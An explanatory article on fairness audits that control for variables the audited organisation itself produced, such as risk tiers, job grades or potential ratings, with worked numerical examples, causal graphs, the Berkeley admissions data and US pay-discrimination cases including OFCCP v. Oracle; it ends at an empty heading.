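# Fairness audits that condition on variables the audited system itself helped produce

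## What does it mean for an audit to condition on a variable the system produced?

A fairness audit checks whether an organisation's decisions differ across groups of people defined by a protected attribute, usually race, sex or age. Auditors usually compare people who are alike in some other respect, such as job grade or credit score, because any remaining difference between the groups is then harder to attribute to other causes. This becomes a problem when the organisation under audit assigned the grade or score itself.

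A hypothetical lender uses its own model to sort applicants into risk tiers, and loan officers then approve or refuse them. An auditor finds that the lender approves a smaller share of Black applicants than of white applicants. The lender answers that the fair comparison is between applicants in the same tier, and that within each tier the officers approve both groups at the same rate. Both findings can be correct. But if the model puts Black applicants in worse tiers than white applicants who are just as likely to repay, a comparison within tiers cannot detect this, because it only compares applicants the model put in the same tier.

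Bank examiners make comparisons of this kind. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes one in *Fair Lending — Appendix*, from the August 2025 edition of its examination manual. When a lender uses credit scores to sort applicants into groups with different underwriting requirements, examiners are to evaluate whether "all applicants within each group are treated equally". A "group" here is a band of scores, not a race or a sex.

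A few definitions, with the lender as the example. The raw gap is the difference in outcomes between groups when the auditor holds nothing constant. Write Y = 1 for an approval, A for the protected attribute (w or b) and M for the tier:

raw gap = P(Y = 1 | A = w) − P(Y = 1 | A = b)

Conditioning, or controlling, means comparing only people who share the same value of some variable. The adjusted gap is the difference that remains afterwards. One common version takes the gap inside each tier m and averages over the tiers, weighting each by its share of all applicants:

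adjusted gap = Σₘ P(M = m) × [P(Y = 1 | A = w, M = m) − P(Y = 1 | A = b, M = m)]

The audited system is the full, explicitly stated set of people, rules and models whose fairness is in question. For this lender, that might be the scoring model, the tier cutoffs and the loan officers. A system-produced variable is one whose value the audited system set or influenced, such as the tier or a credit limit that depends on the tier.

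### Why auditors control for anything

If the white applicants have higher incomes and smaller debts on average, part of the raw gap reflects ability to repay, which a lender may properly consider. An auditor who leaves income out will blame the lender for that part too. Version 1.0 of the *Fair Lending* booklet from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, lists three features that make an omitted factor worrying: a high correlation with the protected characteristic, a strong effect on the outcome, and an effect that is systematic. Income plausibly has all three.

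The booklet also says that examiners may add a factor to a statistical model after reading loan files only if the factor derives legitimately from the bank's policies. This rule should keep out excuses that the bank invents afterwards. It looks like a weaker safeguard against the bank's own risk tiers, because they come directly from bank policy.

Adding controls is not a cautious default, because controls can also hide discrimination. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) studied foster-care placement in Michigan, where call screeners decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate and investigators then decide which children to remove from home. They note that raw disparities can overstate or understate discrimination, while the usual regression adjustment can remove the channels through which discrimination works. With conventional controls,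 screeners passed on calls about Black children for investigation at a rate 3.7 percentage points higher than calls about white children. The estimated gap was 5 points between children with the same potential for later maltreatment.

### Three causal graphs

Whether controlling for a variable helps depends on which variables cause which. A causal graph shows this with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Three small graphs cover most of what an auditor needs. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives an example of each.

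A confounder is a common cause: A ← Z → Y. In their example the protected attribute is a job candidate's political belief. Wealth makes candidates more conservative and also buys them better schooling, so an employer who ignores politics will still hire more conservatives. Holding wealth constant removes the false link. (For race or sex it is harder to name such a common cause. Income, for instance, usually sits further down the graph.)

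A mediator M lies on a path from the protected attribute A to the outcome Y (A → M → Y). The standard example is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973, where the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and about 34% of the women, but admitted men and women at roughly similar rates within departments. Department is the mediator, and holding it constant leaves only the direct path from sex to admission. Whether an audit should examine only that path depends on why women applied to the departments they did. If the university had discouraged women from applying to some departments, the audited system would have partly produced the department variable.

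A collider is a variable with two or more causes, such as W in A → W ← Y. Suppose an analyst takes hiring data from labour-union records. Liberals are more likely to join unions, and so are people who have a job. A conservative in those records is probably there because somebody hired him, while a liberal may have joined without a job. Employers will therefore seem to favour conservatives even if they never did. Conditioning on union membership creates this gap, and more data from the same source won't remove it.

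The lender's risk tier can be both a mediator and a collider. Suppose applicants differ in how steady their work is, and the auditor has no record of this. The model infers it from bank transactions, and the loan officer learns about it in the interview. Race and steady work then both affect the tier, and steady work also directly affects approval. If the model marks Black applicants down, those who still reach the second tier will tend to have steadier work than the white applicants there. Officers who applied the same standard to everyone would therefore approve the Black applicants in that tier more often. Equal approval rates within the tier would suggest that officers held Black applicants to a higher standard (the next section includes a numerical example).

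Not every system-produced variable is a bad control. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) give examples of small graphs in which controlling for a consequence of the cause under study does no harm to the estimate. They also show that controlling for an effect of a mediator can do the same damage as controlling for the mediator, because it amounts to controlling for part of it. An auditor who drops the tier from the regression but keeps the credit limit, which depends on the tier, is therefore still partly controlling for the tier.

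### Four ways in

System-produced variables do not always arrive with a label, and some never appear in the list of controls at all.

An audit most visibly conditions on a variable the system produced when it uses that variable as a regression control. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter on fairness tests, describes a familiar exchange in which a study finds that a company pays women less per hour than men in equivalent positions, and a rebuttal says that the gap vanishes after controlling for college grades and performance reviews. The grades came from outside the company, but its managers wrote the reviews, so the next question is why the reviews differ by gender. Comparing people in equivalent positions also controls for a variable the company produced, because the company assigned the positions.

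Reporting results by subgroup conditions on a variable just as adding it to a regression does. An auditor who publishes one approval table per risk tier has conditioned on the tier. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (2020) explains that conditioning on a variable amounts to selecting sub-populations by its values, and that if the variable is a collider, each sub-population has its own selection bias. Unlike regression, tables don't require the auditor to assume a particular mathematical form for the relationship between the controls and the outcome, but they don't correct a poor choice of variable.

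A system-produced variable can also decide who is in the data. An audit of interest rates covers only people the lender offered a loan, so it conditions on approval even though no column called "approved" appears in the analysis. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer for medical researchers, treats this as another form of the same error, in which selection into the sample acts as conditioning on a collider because the exposure and the outcome both affect who enters. The problem also affects checks on accuracy, because a bank learns whether people default only if it lent to them. This form of conditioning is probably the easiest of the four to miss, because the auditor did not choose to condition on anything.

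Finally, a variable that looks like a plain fact about a person may be a record of what the system did to that person earlier. Banks charge higher interest to borrowers they expect to default, and a higher rate makes default more likely. The default then enters the borrower's history and raises the next model's estimate of their risk. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) argues that deleting the past treatment decision from a risk score's inputs does not solve this, since the decision has already changed the outcome that the score predicts. It proposes estimating what each applicant's risk would be under one common distribution of treatments. This relies on a causal model of how treatment affects repayment, which an outside auditor may not have.

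### Where the system ends

Whether the system produced a variable depends on what counts as the system. Suppose the lender replaces its own model with a credit score bought from a vendor. The score is an outside input if the audited system is the lender, but it is as much a system-produced variable as the old tiers were if the audited system is the whole lending process, from application to decision.

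Conditioning on a mediator blocks the path through it, whoever built the mediator. The system's boundary determines whether the audit should have found the effect that this removes. A lender can fairly say that it did not design a vendor's score and cannot repair it, but it did choose to buy the score, and it set the cutoffs. The FDIC's examination procedures cover scores built inside and outside the bank. Examiners are to identify whether each scorecard was developed by an in-house department, an affiliate or a vendor. For a credit bureau score, they are also to identify the bank's basis for using it and the reasons for its cutoffs.

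The boundary of the audited system can be drawn much more widely. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives an example in which racial discrimination in policing produces racial differences in criminal records, and an employer with a race-neutral rule about records then turns down equally qualified Black applicants more often. No employer produced those records. An audit of the employer would treat them differently from an audit of the labour market, and neither audit would be wrong.

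An audit needs to state the system's boundary and give a reason for it. Baron and colleagues do so in the child-protection study. People who phone in reports may discriminate too, but most of them do not work for the agency, so the study starts with the call screeners. Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for later maltreatment, and the screeners accounted for between 13% and 19% of that disparity. Starting one step later, with the investigators, would have missed the screeners' share, although that choice would have been easy to defend because investigators make the final decision.

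### Equal grades or equal people

An auditor of the lender might ask whether loan officers treat Black and white applicants in the same tier alike, which concerns only the last step of the process. Or the auditor might ask whether Black and white applicants who are equally good risks have equal chances of a loan, which concerns the whole process. Much of the disagreement over controls seems to come from people answering one question and reporting the result as an answer to the other.

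Bohren and colleagues formalize the distinction. Suppose S is everything the decision-maker sees apart from group membership. Direct discrimination occurs when the decision rule assigns different actions to members of two groups with the same S. Total discrimination occurs when equally qualified people from different groups face different probabilities of an action. In their example, a nurse rates each patient's risk as low, medium or high, and a doctor uses this score to decide whom to screen for cancer. The nurse scores Black patients too low. The doctor screens white patients who score medium or high, but Black patients only if they score high. Comparing patients with the same score reveals the doctor's double standard but not the nurse's bias.

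Conditioning on the tier is therefore sensible for the last-step question, so long as the officers see little that the auditor does not. It helps locate a fault. If officers treat cases in the same tier alike, retraining the officers will not help, and the auditor can examine the model instead. Conditioning on the tier does not work for the whole-process question, because the tier is part of what is being audited.

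An auditor asking the whole-process question must hold something else constant. Bohren and colleagues call this the reference qualification, the measure by which the auditor decides that two people are equally qualified. The choice of measure can reverse the answer. In another version of their medical example, one economist gives Black and white patients identical nurse's files and finds that the doctor slightly favours Black patients. Another has the patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds a slight advantage for white patients, because the nurse writes up their histories in more serious language. A third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds a large advantage for white patients, partly because Black patients less often know their family history. All three measure correctly, but each treats patients as equal at a different stage of the process.

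This also lets us treat the raw and adjusted gaps as cases of total discrimination with different reference qualifications. If the reference qualification is S, total discrimination equals direct discrimination, which is the gap within tiers for a lender whose officers see only the tier. If the reference qualification is a constant, so that everyone counts as equally qualified, total discrimination equals the raw gap. Most serious auditors want a reference qualification somewhere between these two.

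US bank supervision has moved towards narrower audits. The FDIC's *IV-4 References* (2025) confirms that the agency now examines lenders only for disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. It no longer examines for disparate impact, where a neutral policy falls harder on one group without sufficient justification. Disparate treatment can occur before the last step, since using race in a scoring model would be disparate treatment at the tiering stage. But if a model ignores race and still ranks equally good risks from different groups unequally, the issue is disparate impact, and finding it requires a comparison that does not hold the tier constant.

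The in-between choices are hard to measure. The lender would like to compare applicants by whether they would repay, but it can observe repayment only for people who got a loan. Baron and colleagues wanted to compare children by their potential for later maltreatment. Their main proxy was whether a new investigation would follow within six months if the child stayed at home, and a new investigation happens only when a call screener decides to open one. They report similar results with a wide range of other proxies, which offers some reassurance. Still, even their careful choice of reference qualification relied on a variable that the audited system helped produce.

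## How can conditioning on a grade or score hide a disparity, or invent one?

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B, and half of each group would repay a loan. The model puts 500 applicants from group A in the upper tier but only 300 from group B. Loan officers then approve 80% of the upper tier and 40% of the lower tier, regardless of group.

| | Group A | Group B |
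|---|---|---|
| Upper tier, approved / applied | 400 / 500 | 240 / 300 |
| Lower tier, approved / applied | 200 / 500 | 280 / 700 |
| All approvals | 600 (60%) | 520 (52%) |

The raw gap is 8 percentage points. The gap within each tier is zero, so the adjusted gap is zero too. When officers look only at the tier, the raw gap equals the difference in how often the groups reach the upper tier times the difference in approval rates between the tiers:

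(0.5 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.08

The first factor comes entirely from the model, and a comparison within tiers leaves it out. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in a finding of zero disparity. If the model had split the 800 upper-tier places evenly, each group would have received 560 loans, so the tiering left group B with 40 fewer.

The raw gap understates the harm to applicants in group B who would repay. Suppose everyone in the upper tier would repay. Then all 500 of group A's good risks are in the upper tier, while 200 of group B's are in the lower one. The lender approves 80% of the good risks in group A and 64% in group B, a gap of 16 points. Among applicants who would not repay, it approves 40% in each group.

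The lender passes the conditional demographic parity test, which requires equal approval rates among people who share the chosen characteristics. *Testing discrimination in practice* lists this test as having "weak moral justification". That seems right when the lender chose the characteristics, because the lender passes as long as officers follow the tiers, no matter how the model assigned them.

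If officers also discriminate, conditioning shrinks the gap instead of removing it. Suppose they approve 78% of group B applicants in one tier and 38% in the other. Group B then gets 500 loans, and the raw gap is 10 points but the adjusted gap is 2.

An organisation can hide a gap in this way without running a regression. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, note that normalising a number by a variable also conditions on that variable, as when researchers adjust citation counts for scientific field. Likewise, a company conditions on job grade when it reports each person's pay as a percentage of the median for their grade.

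They also show that the direct effect of a group characteristic depends on how finely the analyst describes the process. If an analyst discovers an intermediate step and controls for it, the direct effect can disappear, even though the total effect and everyone's treatment stay the same. An organisation that records many intermediate steps therefore gives its defenders more ways to make the direct effect disappear.

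### How a grade invents an advantage

Conditioning on a grade usually creates a false disparity only when the people making the final decision know something relevant that the auditor does not, such as how steady a loan applicant's work is.

Let G = 1 for members of the group that the grading may mark down and G = 0 for everyone else. U is merit that the auditor cannot see, M is the grade and Y is the outcome, such as pay:

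M = dG + lU + e

Y = aG + bM + cU

Here d is the direct effect of group membership on the grade, l is how strongly the grade reflects merit, and e is random error in the grading. In the outcome equation, a is the decision-makers' own treatment of the group, b is the weight they give the grade, and c is the weight they give merit they observe for themselves. U and e have mean zero and variances s and t. Both are independent of G and of each other, so the groups have equal merit on average.

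Substituting the grade equation into the outcome equation gives the effect of the whole process on the group, a + bd. The auditor instead regresses Y on G and M. To find the coefficient on G:

1. Rearrange the grade equation to get M − dG = lU + e. Once we undo the marking-down, the grade is a noisy measure of merit.
2. The best linear estimate of U from this measure is k(M − dG). The factor k is the covariance of U with lU + e, divided by the variance of lU + e, so k = ls/(l²s + t).
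3. Put this estimate in place of U in the outcome equation. The result is Y = (a − cdk)G + (b + ck)M, plus a remainder uncorrelated with both G and M.

The audit therefore reports a − cdk. If a = 0, d = −1 and every other parameter is 1, then k = 1/2. In that case, the whole process puts the group at a disadvantage of 1 unit, but the audit reports an advantage of 0.5.

Among people with a grade of 0, those outside the group have merit and grading error that add up to 0, so their merit averages 0. Members of the group started one unit behind, so to reach the same grade their merit and error must add up to 1. On average, half of that is merit. The decision-makers notice this extra merit and reward it, but the auditor sees only that members do better than other people with the same grade.

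More accurate grading increases the false advantage. If the error variance t is 3, k falls to 1/4 and the false advantage is 0.25. If the grade contains no random error, the false advantage is 1. So if managers also act on what they see for themselves, an employer can't justify controlling for its ratings merely by showing that they track performance closely.

The error can also hide real discrimination at the last step by offsetting it. Let a = −0.5, so that decision-makers treat the group worse than others with the same grade and merit. The audit then reports a disparity of exactly zero, although the whole process leaves the group 1.5 units worse off.

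A simulation in the textbook chapter *Directed Acyclic Graphs* follows the same equations. It has 10,000 workers, about half of them women, and ability has the same distribution in both sexes. Discrimination lowers women's wages by 1 unit directly and lowers their occupational level by 2 units, which costs them another 2 in wages. With no controls, the regression shows women earning 3.07 less than men. Controlling for occupation changes the estimate to an advantage of 0.60, and controlling for ability as well changes it to a penalty of 0.99, close to the true direct effect. The formula predicts −3, +0.6 and −1 for these three estimates.

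The simulation shows that a reversal is possible, but not how common reversals are in real workplaces. It gives ability a large direct effect on wages (c = 2). If c were 0.5, controlling for occupation would shrink the estimated direct penalty to 0.6 without reversing it.

If an audit leaves the grade out to fix this, the regression measures the effect of the whole process, not of the last step alone. Traag and Waltman note that there is no straightforward way to identify the direct effect if U is unobserved. They also criticise adding every plausible control and treating any remaining gap as causal. Adding controls helps only if they supply the missing information about merit without opening another non-causal path.

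### Conditioning on what happened after the decision

Outcomes recorded after a decision can mislead an auditor in a similar way, because the decision may have affected them. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, give the example of a judge who decides whether to detain defendants before trial, where the outcome is whether a defendant commits a new crime. The paper divides defendants into four types: those who would offend whatever the judge decides, those who would offend only if released, those who would offend only if detained, and those who would never offend.

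The judge detains 80%, 50%, 50% and 20% of these types respectively, at the same rates in groups A and B. But an auditor who looks only at people who committed a new crime finds a 10-point gap, because the judge detained 60% of those in group A and 50% of those in group B.

Group A has more people who would offend whether or not they were detained (150 out of 500, compared with 100 out of 500 in group B), and the judge detains this type most often. The raw detention rates also differ, at 50% for group A and 44% for group B. Whether the judge is fair depends on accepting the four types as the reference qualification, and no court record contains these types. Still, the observed outcome is a poor substitute for them because it partly reflects whether the judge detained the person.

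### Berkeley: the cost of leaving a variable out

The raw gap is not always the better number. In the Berkeley admissions data, the university admitted 44.2% of its 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants, a raw gap of nearly 10 points. As Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the departments separately in 1975 and found no significant differences between the sexes. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. The three concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination.

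The six largest departments show how this works:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Together these departments admitted about 45% of the men and 30% of the women. About half of the men applied to A or B, the two easiest to enter, but only 7% of the women did. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) weighted each department's admission rates by its share of all applicants, as in the adjusted-gap formula above, and got averages of 39% for men and 43% for women.

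Nearly all of the average 4-point advantage for women comes from department A, and the differences in the other five departments roughly cancel. Bhadane and colleagues warn about this kind of averaging, because the average gap can be zero when one department favours men and another favours women. An auditor should therefore report the gap in each stratum as well as the average.

### Simpson's paradox

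Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In the strict version, an association between two variables has one sign in the combined data and the opposite sign in every subgroup. Berkeley is a looser case because departments C and E admitted men at slightly higher rates. Edward Simpson described the paradox in 1951, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had reported similar effects around 1900.

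Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, shows that the data alone cannot determine whether the combined table or the separate subgroup tables give the right answer. Suppose two studies produce identical data, in which a treatment looks harmful overall but helpful in each of two subgroups. In the first study, the subgroups are men and women, and the separate tables are right because sex may have influenced who got the treatment. In the second, the subgroups are patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, and the combined table is right because changing blood pressure is one way the treatment works.

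Pearl's back-door criterion allows controlling for a single variable Z when estimating the total effect of X on Y only if X does not affect Z and Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. The lender's tier fails the first condition if group membership affects the tier. Department at Berkeley also fails it if sex affected where people applied. Bickel and his co-authors could still reasonably control for department because they were studying the committees' decisions, not the total effect of sex on admission.

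Pearl also describes a graph in which adding five controls one at a time can reverse the association at every step, and the right answer alternates between the separate and the combined data. Two parties to a dispute could each stop at the control that suits them without making an arithmetic mistake.

### The replies to the Berkeley analysis

The statistician William Kruskal objected in an exchange with Bickel that some unseen factor, such as state of residence, might affect both department and admission. Bhadane and colleagues add the example of technical skills specific to a department. If such a factor exists, department is a collider, and comparing men and women within departments could mislead in the same way as comparing people within grades.

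Suppose women applied to department A only if they were exceptionally well prepared. The women in its applicant pool would then be stronger than the men, and a fair committee would admit a larger share of them. The 20-point advantage for women might be smaller than their qualifications warranted. The admissions table has no measure of qualifications, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

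Bhadane and colleagues found that a model with no direct effect of sex could have produced the six-department data if such hidden causes are possible. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these data. Their bounds for department A put the direct effect of being a woman anywhere between about −84 and +80 percentage points. The bounds rest on almost no assumptions about the hidden cause, and either extreme is hard to believe. But narrowing them requires information about the applicants that more rows of the same table would not supply.

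The other reply is that department may reflect unfair treatment by the university. A university can discourage women from applying to some fields, and it also influences how many students each department can take. If Berkeley had given less money to the fields that women preferred, those fields would have had fewer places and lower admission rates. Women could then have been admitted at a lower overall rate because of the university's budget, even if every committee had treated men and women alike.

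This would not refute the conclusion about the committees, but it would make that conclusion a poor answer to whether the university treated women fairly. The raw gap would be a poor answer too, because it also includes choices of field that the university did not influence.

### When conditioning works

This table compares the cases under the linear model. Negative numbers mean a disadvantage for the group. Every quantity not listed equals 1, so k is always 1/2.

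| Result of conditioning | a, last-step treatment | d, effect on grade | c, weight on unseen merit | Whole process | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolates the last step | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Gives the right answer to both questions | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hides the gap | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Hides the gap by cancellation | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Shrinks the gap | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
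| Reverses the gap | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Shows a gap where the whole process has none | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | +1.5 |

Conditioning on the grade isolates the last step if decision-makers act on no relevant information that the auditor lacks (c = 0) or if group membership has no effect on the grade (d = 0). In the second case, it also answers the whole-process question. If the grading marks the group down and decision-makers act on merit that the auditor can't see, the adjusted gap makes the last step look more favorable to the group than it was. Measured discrimination against the group at that step then shrinks if a is larger than cdk in size, disappears if they are equal, and changes sign if a is smaller.

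In the last row, decision-makers know the group's grades are one unit too low and add the unit back. The group gets the outcome it should, but the audit shows favouritism of 1.5 units towards it. An organisation that corrects for its own biased ratings could therefore look worse in this kind of audit than one that leaves them alone.

All of these cases assume that the groups have equal merit. Without that assumption, two different companies can produce identical records. One company marks down an equally good group by 1 unit and then treats everyone alike. At the other, the group's merit really is 1 unit lower on average, the grades reflect this fairly, and decision-makers give the group a 1-unit preference. In both companies, the group's grades and outcomes are 1 unit lower on average, and its members do 0.5 units better than other people with the same grade. An auditor who has only group,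 grade and outcome cannot tell the two companies apart, and needs evidence about merit that does not come from the grade.

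## Should an organisation's own grades and ratings count as controls when it is accused of bias?

A court has to decide the case even if the employer's records may not show whether its grades are fair. US courts have mostly dealt with this by assigning the burden of proof. When an employer attributes a pay gap to grades or ratings that it assigned itself, the employees may argue that these are what lawyers call tainted variables, controls that may reflect the discrimination at issue. Courts usually keep such a control in the analysis unless the employees prove that it is tainted.

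*Ottaviani v. State University of New York* (1989) concerned women's pay at the university's New Paltz campus, where the parties disagreed about using academic rank as a control. The appeals court asked whether rank at that campus was tainted by discrimination. The women lost on this point because their studies of rank left out important influences on promotion and did not show statistically significant differences, while the university had persuasive evidence that it had assigned ranks and promotions fairly between 1973 and 1984. In *Smith v. Xerox* (1999), which concerned layoffs, the same court said that performance scores belonged in the regression unless there was evidence that they were tainted.

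*Morgan v. United Parcel Service* (2004) shows why judges like this rule. Black managers left past pay out of their regression because, they argued, discrimination had already shaped it. Their only evidence was that a racial gap in current pay appeared once past pay was left out. The court rightly called this bootstrapping, because the same gap would appear if past pay reflected real differences in experience. But by the same logic, a gap that disappears when past pay is included doesn't show that past pay was fair. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't make the adjusted gap a better estimate of discrimination.

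An employer can't defeat a pay regression just by naming a variable that the regression omits. The Supreme Court held in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986) that a regression can count as evidence without including every measurable influence on pay. The Department of Labor's *Judges' Deskbook* (2021), a guide for the department's administrative judges, describes a 1995 ruling that an employer can't rely on conjecture about missing factors and must produce evidence that they explain the disparity. Once the employer produces the variable, though, the employees have to challenge it, even if their own managers assigned its values.

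### The contractor agency's 2006 standards

The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), part of the Labor Department, enforced Executive Order 11246, which barred federal contractors from discriminating. In 2006, OFCCP set out how it would judge contractors' pay in *Interpreting Nondiscrimination Requirements of Executive Order 11246*, which cited all three appeals-court cases.

In the late 1990s the agency compared employees within each employer's own pay grades, on the theory that an employer who puts two jobs in one grade has already recognised them as similar. Contractors widely criticised this at the time because they thought their own grades were too crude for a fair comparison. The 2006 standards abandoned the theory. Investigators could use a grade for comparison only after establishing, from job descriptions and interviews, that the people in it did similar work with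 similar responsibility and skills.

The agency would then run a regression on these comparable employees, controlling for legitimate influences on pay such as education, experience and performance. It treated a gap of two or more standard deviations as statistically significant, and except in unusual cases it also wanted individual examples of discrimination. It could leave out a factor if it had proof that the factor was "actually tainted by the employer's discrimination". To prove this, investigators had to examine the factor itself, for example by studying who received which ratings. They could not infer taint from how the factor changed the pay gap, which was the mistake in *Morgan*.

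The standards worked better against false labels than against unfair assignments. Suppose a woman does the work of a level 5 engineer but has the title and pay of level 4. Investigators would compare her with level 5 men because her work matches theirs. Now suppose her manager keeps her on level 4 work although she could do the harder job. Her work is different from that of the level 5 men, so investigators would not compare her pay with theirs. The agency would have needed a separate case about assignment or promotion, and in 2006 it was still studying how to test promotions.

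Robart (2018) recounts in *Moussouris v. Microsoft Corp* that Henry Farber, an economist who testified for the women suing Microsoft, called job title, career stage and stock level tainted variables. Farber warned that controlling for title could understate the gender pay gap because women were "systematically under-leveled relative to men".

OFCCP withdrew the 2006 standards in 2013 and gave its investigators more room to choose their comparisons. The problem of employer-assigned levels remained.

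### OFCCP v. Oracle

The agency audited the California headquarters of the software company Oracle in 2014 and sued in January 2017. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020) puts the wages in dispute at $400 million.

According to the law firm Seyfarth, the complaint's regression controlled for job title, full-time status, exempt status (which concerns overtime pay), global career level, job specialty, estimated prior experience and tenure. It still found significant gaps for women and for Asian and Black employees, so the complaint did not need to argue that any of these controls were tainted.

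By the trial in December 2019, the agency was also claiming that Oracle steered members of these groups into lower-paid jobs. This made career level a contested control. If Oracle had steered people, holding level constant would hide the harm, but if it had not, leaving level out would mean comparing senior engineers with junior ones.

The agency's expert, the economist Janice Madden, compared people within broad job functions such as product development, using rough measures of their background. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *Oracle Case Shows More Reform Needed at Anti-Discrimination Agency*, an opinion piece hostile to OFCCP, objects that the agency judged experience by age and time at Oracle, and education by level of degree, whether or not the degree was relevant. If women take more career breaks than men, using age overstates women's experience and exaggerates the pay gap.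 Oracle's expert, Ali Saad, wanted finer comparisons that accounted for the product people worked on and their part of the organisation.

Judge Richard Clark ruled for Oracle in September 2020. The employers' association ASE lists his main findings:

- On pay, Madden had not compared people who did similar work. The jobs required particular skills and involved particular products, and an employee's place in the organisation affected pay. Her model assumed away these possible explanations for the gap.
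- On steering, her model "does not attempt to study steering" and left out the major factor influencing which job an employee held.
- On mechanism, lower-level managers made most pay decisions, but the agency blamed senior executives and human resources staff.

The agency could justify leaving level out of the pay regression only by showing that Oracle assigned levels unfairly, which its steering analysis failed to do. That failure does not show that the levels were fair, even if the legal result is the same. The judge also answered a narrower question than many auditors would ask. HR Policy Association's *DOL Judge Rules No Systemic Bias* (2020) quotes him as saying the case was "about discrimination, not simply a disparity".

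The Labor Department did not appeal. In its *Statement by OFCCP Director Craig Leen* (2020), Leen noted that the judge had relied heavily on witnesses' credibility and on the lack of supporting qualitative evidence.

A private suit against Oracle went better for the employees, at least at first. Bloomberg's *Oracle women score major win in court battle over equal pay* (2020) reports that a California judge refused to throw out a study by the economist David Neumark, who found that women at Oracle earned 13% less than their male counterparts. The judge thought Neumark had a reasonable basis for saying that education, experience, tenure and performance scores did not explain the gap between men and women in the same job code. A comparison within job codes cannot detect unfair assignment to the codes, but it's much less open to the objection that defeated Madden. The ruling allowed the study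 as evidence but did not decide whether Neumark was right.

Dividing jobs into finer groups doesn't always help the employer. In *OFCCP v. Greenwood Mills* (1995), which the deskbook also describes, an administrative judge pooled three groups of entry-level jobs and found no case of discrimination. The Secretary of Labor reversed that finding because the three groups required different qualifications, and pooling them had hidden a disparity in the hiring of women for one of them. An auditor therefore can't judge whether a grouping is fair by which side it favours.

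### When a company rates "potential"

Auditors can sometimes check a rating against what happened later. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue did this in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2022), using records on about 30,000 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain. Managers rated these employees on performance and, separately, on potential, a forecast of how well someone would do in a bigger job.

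Women received higher performance ratings than men on average but lower potential ratings, and they were about 14% less likely to be promoted. Differences in potential ratings accounted for 30% to 50% of the promotion gap. An audit that controlled for potential could therefore remove up to half of the gap from its results.

The company could defend controlling for potential ratings if they accurately forecast performance. Men and women with the same rating should then go on to perform about equally well. Benson and his co-authors found that the women did better, both on average and among people at the margin of promotion. The comparison at the margin is important because group averages can differ even when everyone is held to the same promotion standard. Women's next potential ratings stayed low even when they had outperformed their earlier ones.

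This is much better evidence of taint than the rating gap alone, but it depends on later performance ratings, which managers at the same company also assigned. The comparison would exaggerate the bias in potential ratings if managers rated women's performance too generously, and understate it if they were too harsh. The study also covers only one company, so it doesn't show whether another employer's ratings are tainted.

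### US contractors after 2025, and the European approach

President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on January 21, 2025. According to a notice in the deskbook, the Labor Department told its staff three days later to stop all investigations and enforcement under the order. OFCCP still has separate statutory duties concerning disabled workers and veterans. In April 2025, Trump issued another executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact enforcement.

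The court rulings on tainted variables still stand, because they rest on civil rights statutes such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which a president cannot revoke. The main loss is an agency that could audit contractors' pay for race and sex discrimination without waiting for a complaint. Employees who suspect pay discrimination often can't see what their colleagues earn, so they may never get to argue about controls.

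The EU's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive requires employers with at least 100 workers to report gender pay gaps, both across the whole workforce and within each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. Member states had to put the directive into national law by June 7, 2026, and the first reports, from larger employers, are due in 2027.

The employer draws up these categories, in some cases together with workers' representatives. It must do so non-arbitrarily, using objective and gender-neutral criteria that include skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. If average pay in a category differs by 5% or more between women and men, and the employer neither justifies the difference on such criteria nor fixes it within six months, it must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives.

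Suppose a company has two categories, paying €60,000 and €40,000, and puts 70% of men but only 30% of women in the higher one. Men earn €54,000 on average and women €46,000, a gap of about 15%, but the gap within each category is zero. The company's report will show the 15% gap, but nothing triggers a joint assessment.

Workers could still challenge the categories. "Work of equal value" can include quite different jobs, so they might argue that some work in the lower category belongs in the higher one. But if the company promotes men more readily, the work in the two categories may really differ in value, and the directive's 5% test then has the same weakness as OFCCP's 2006 standards.

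### The Harvard personal rating

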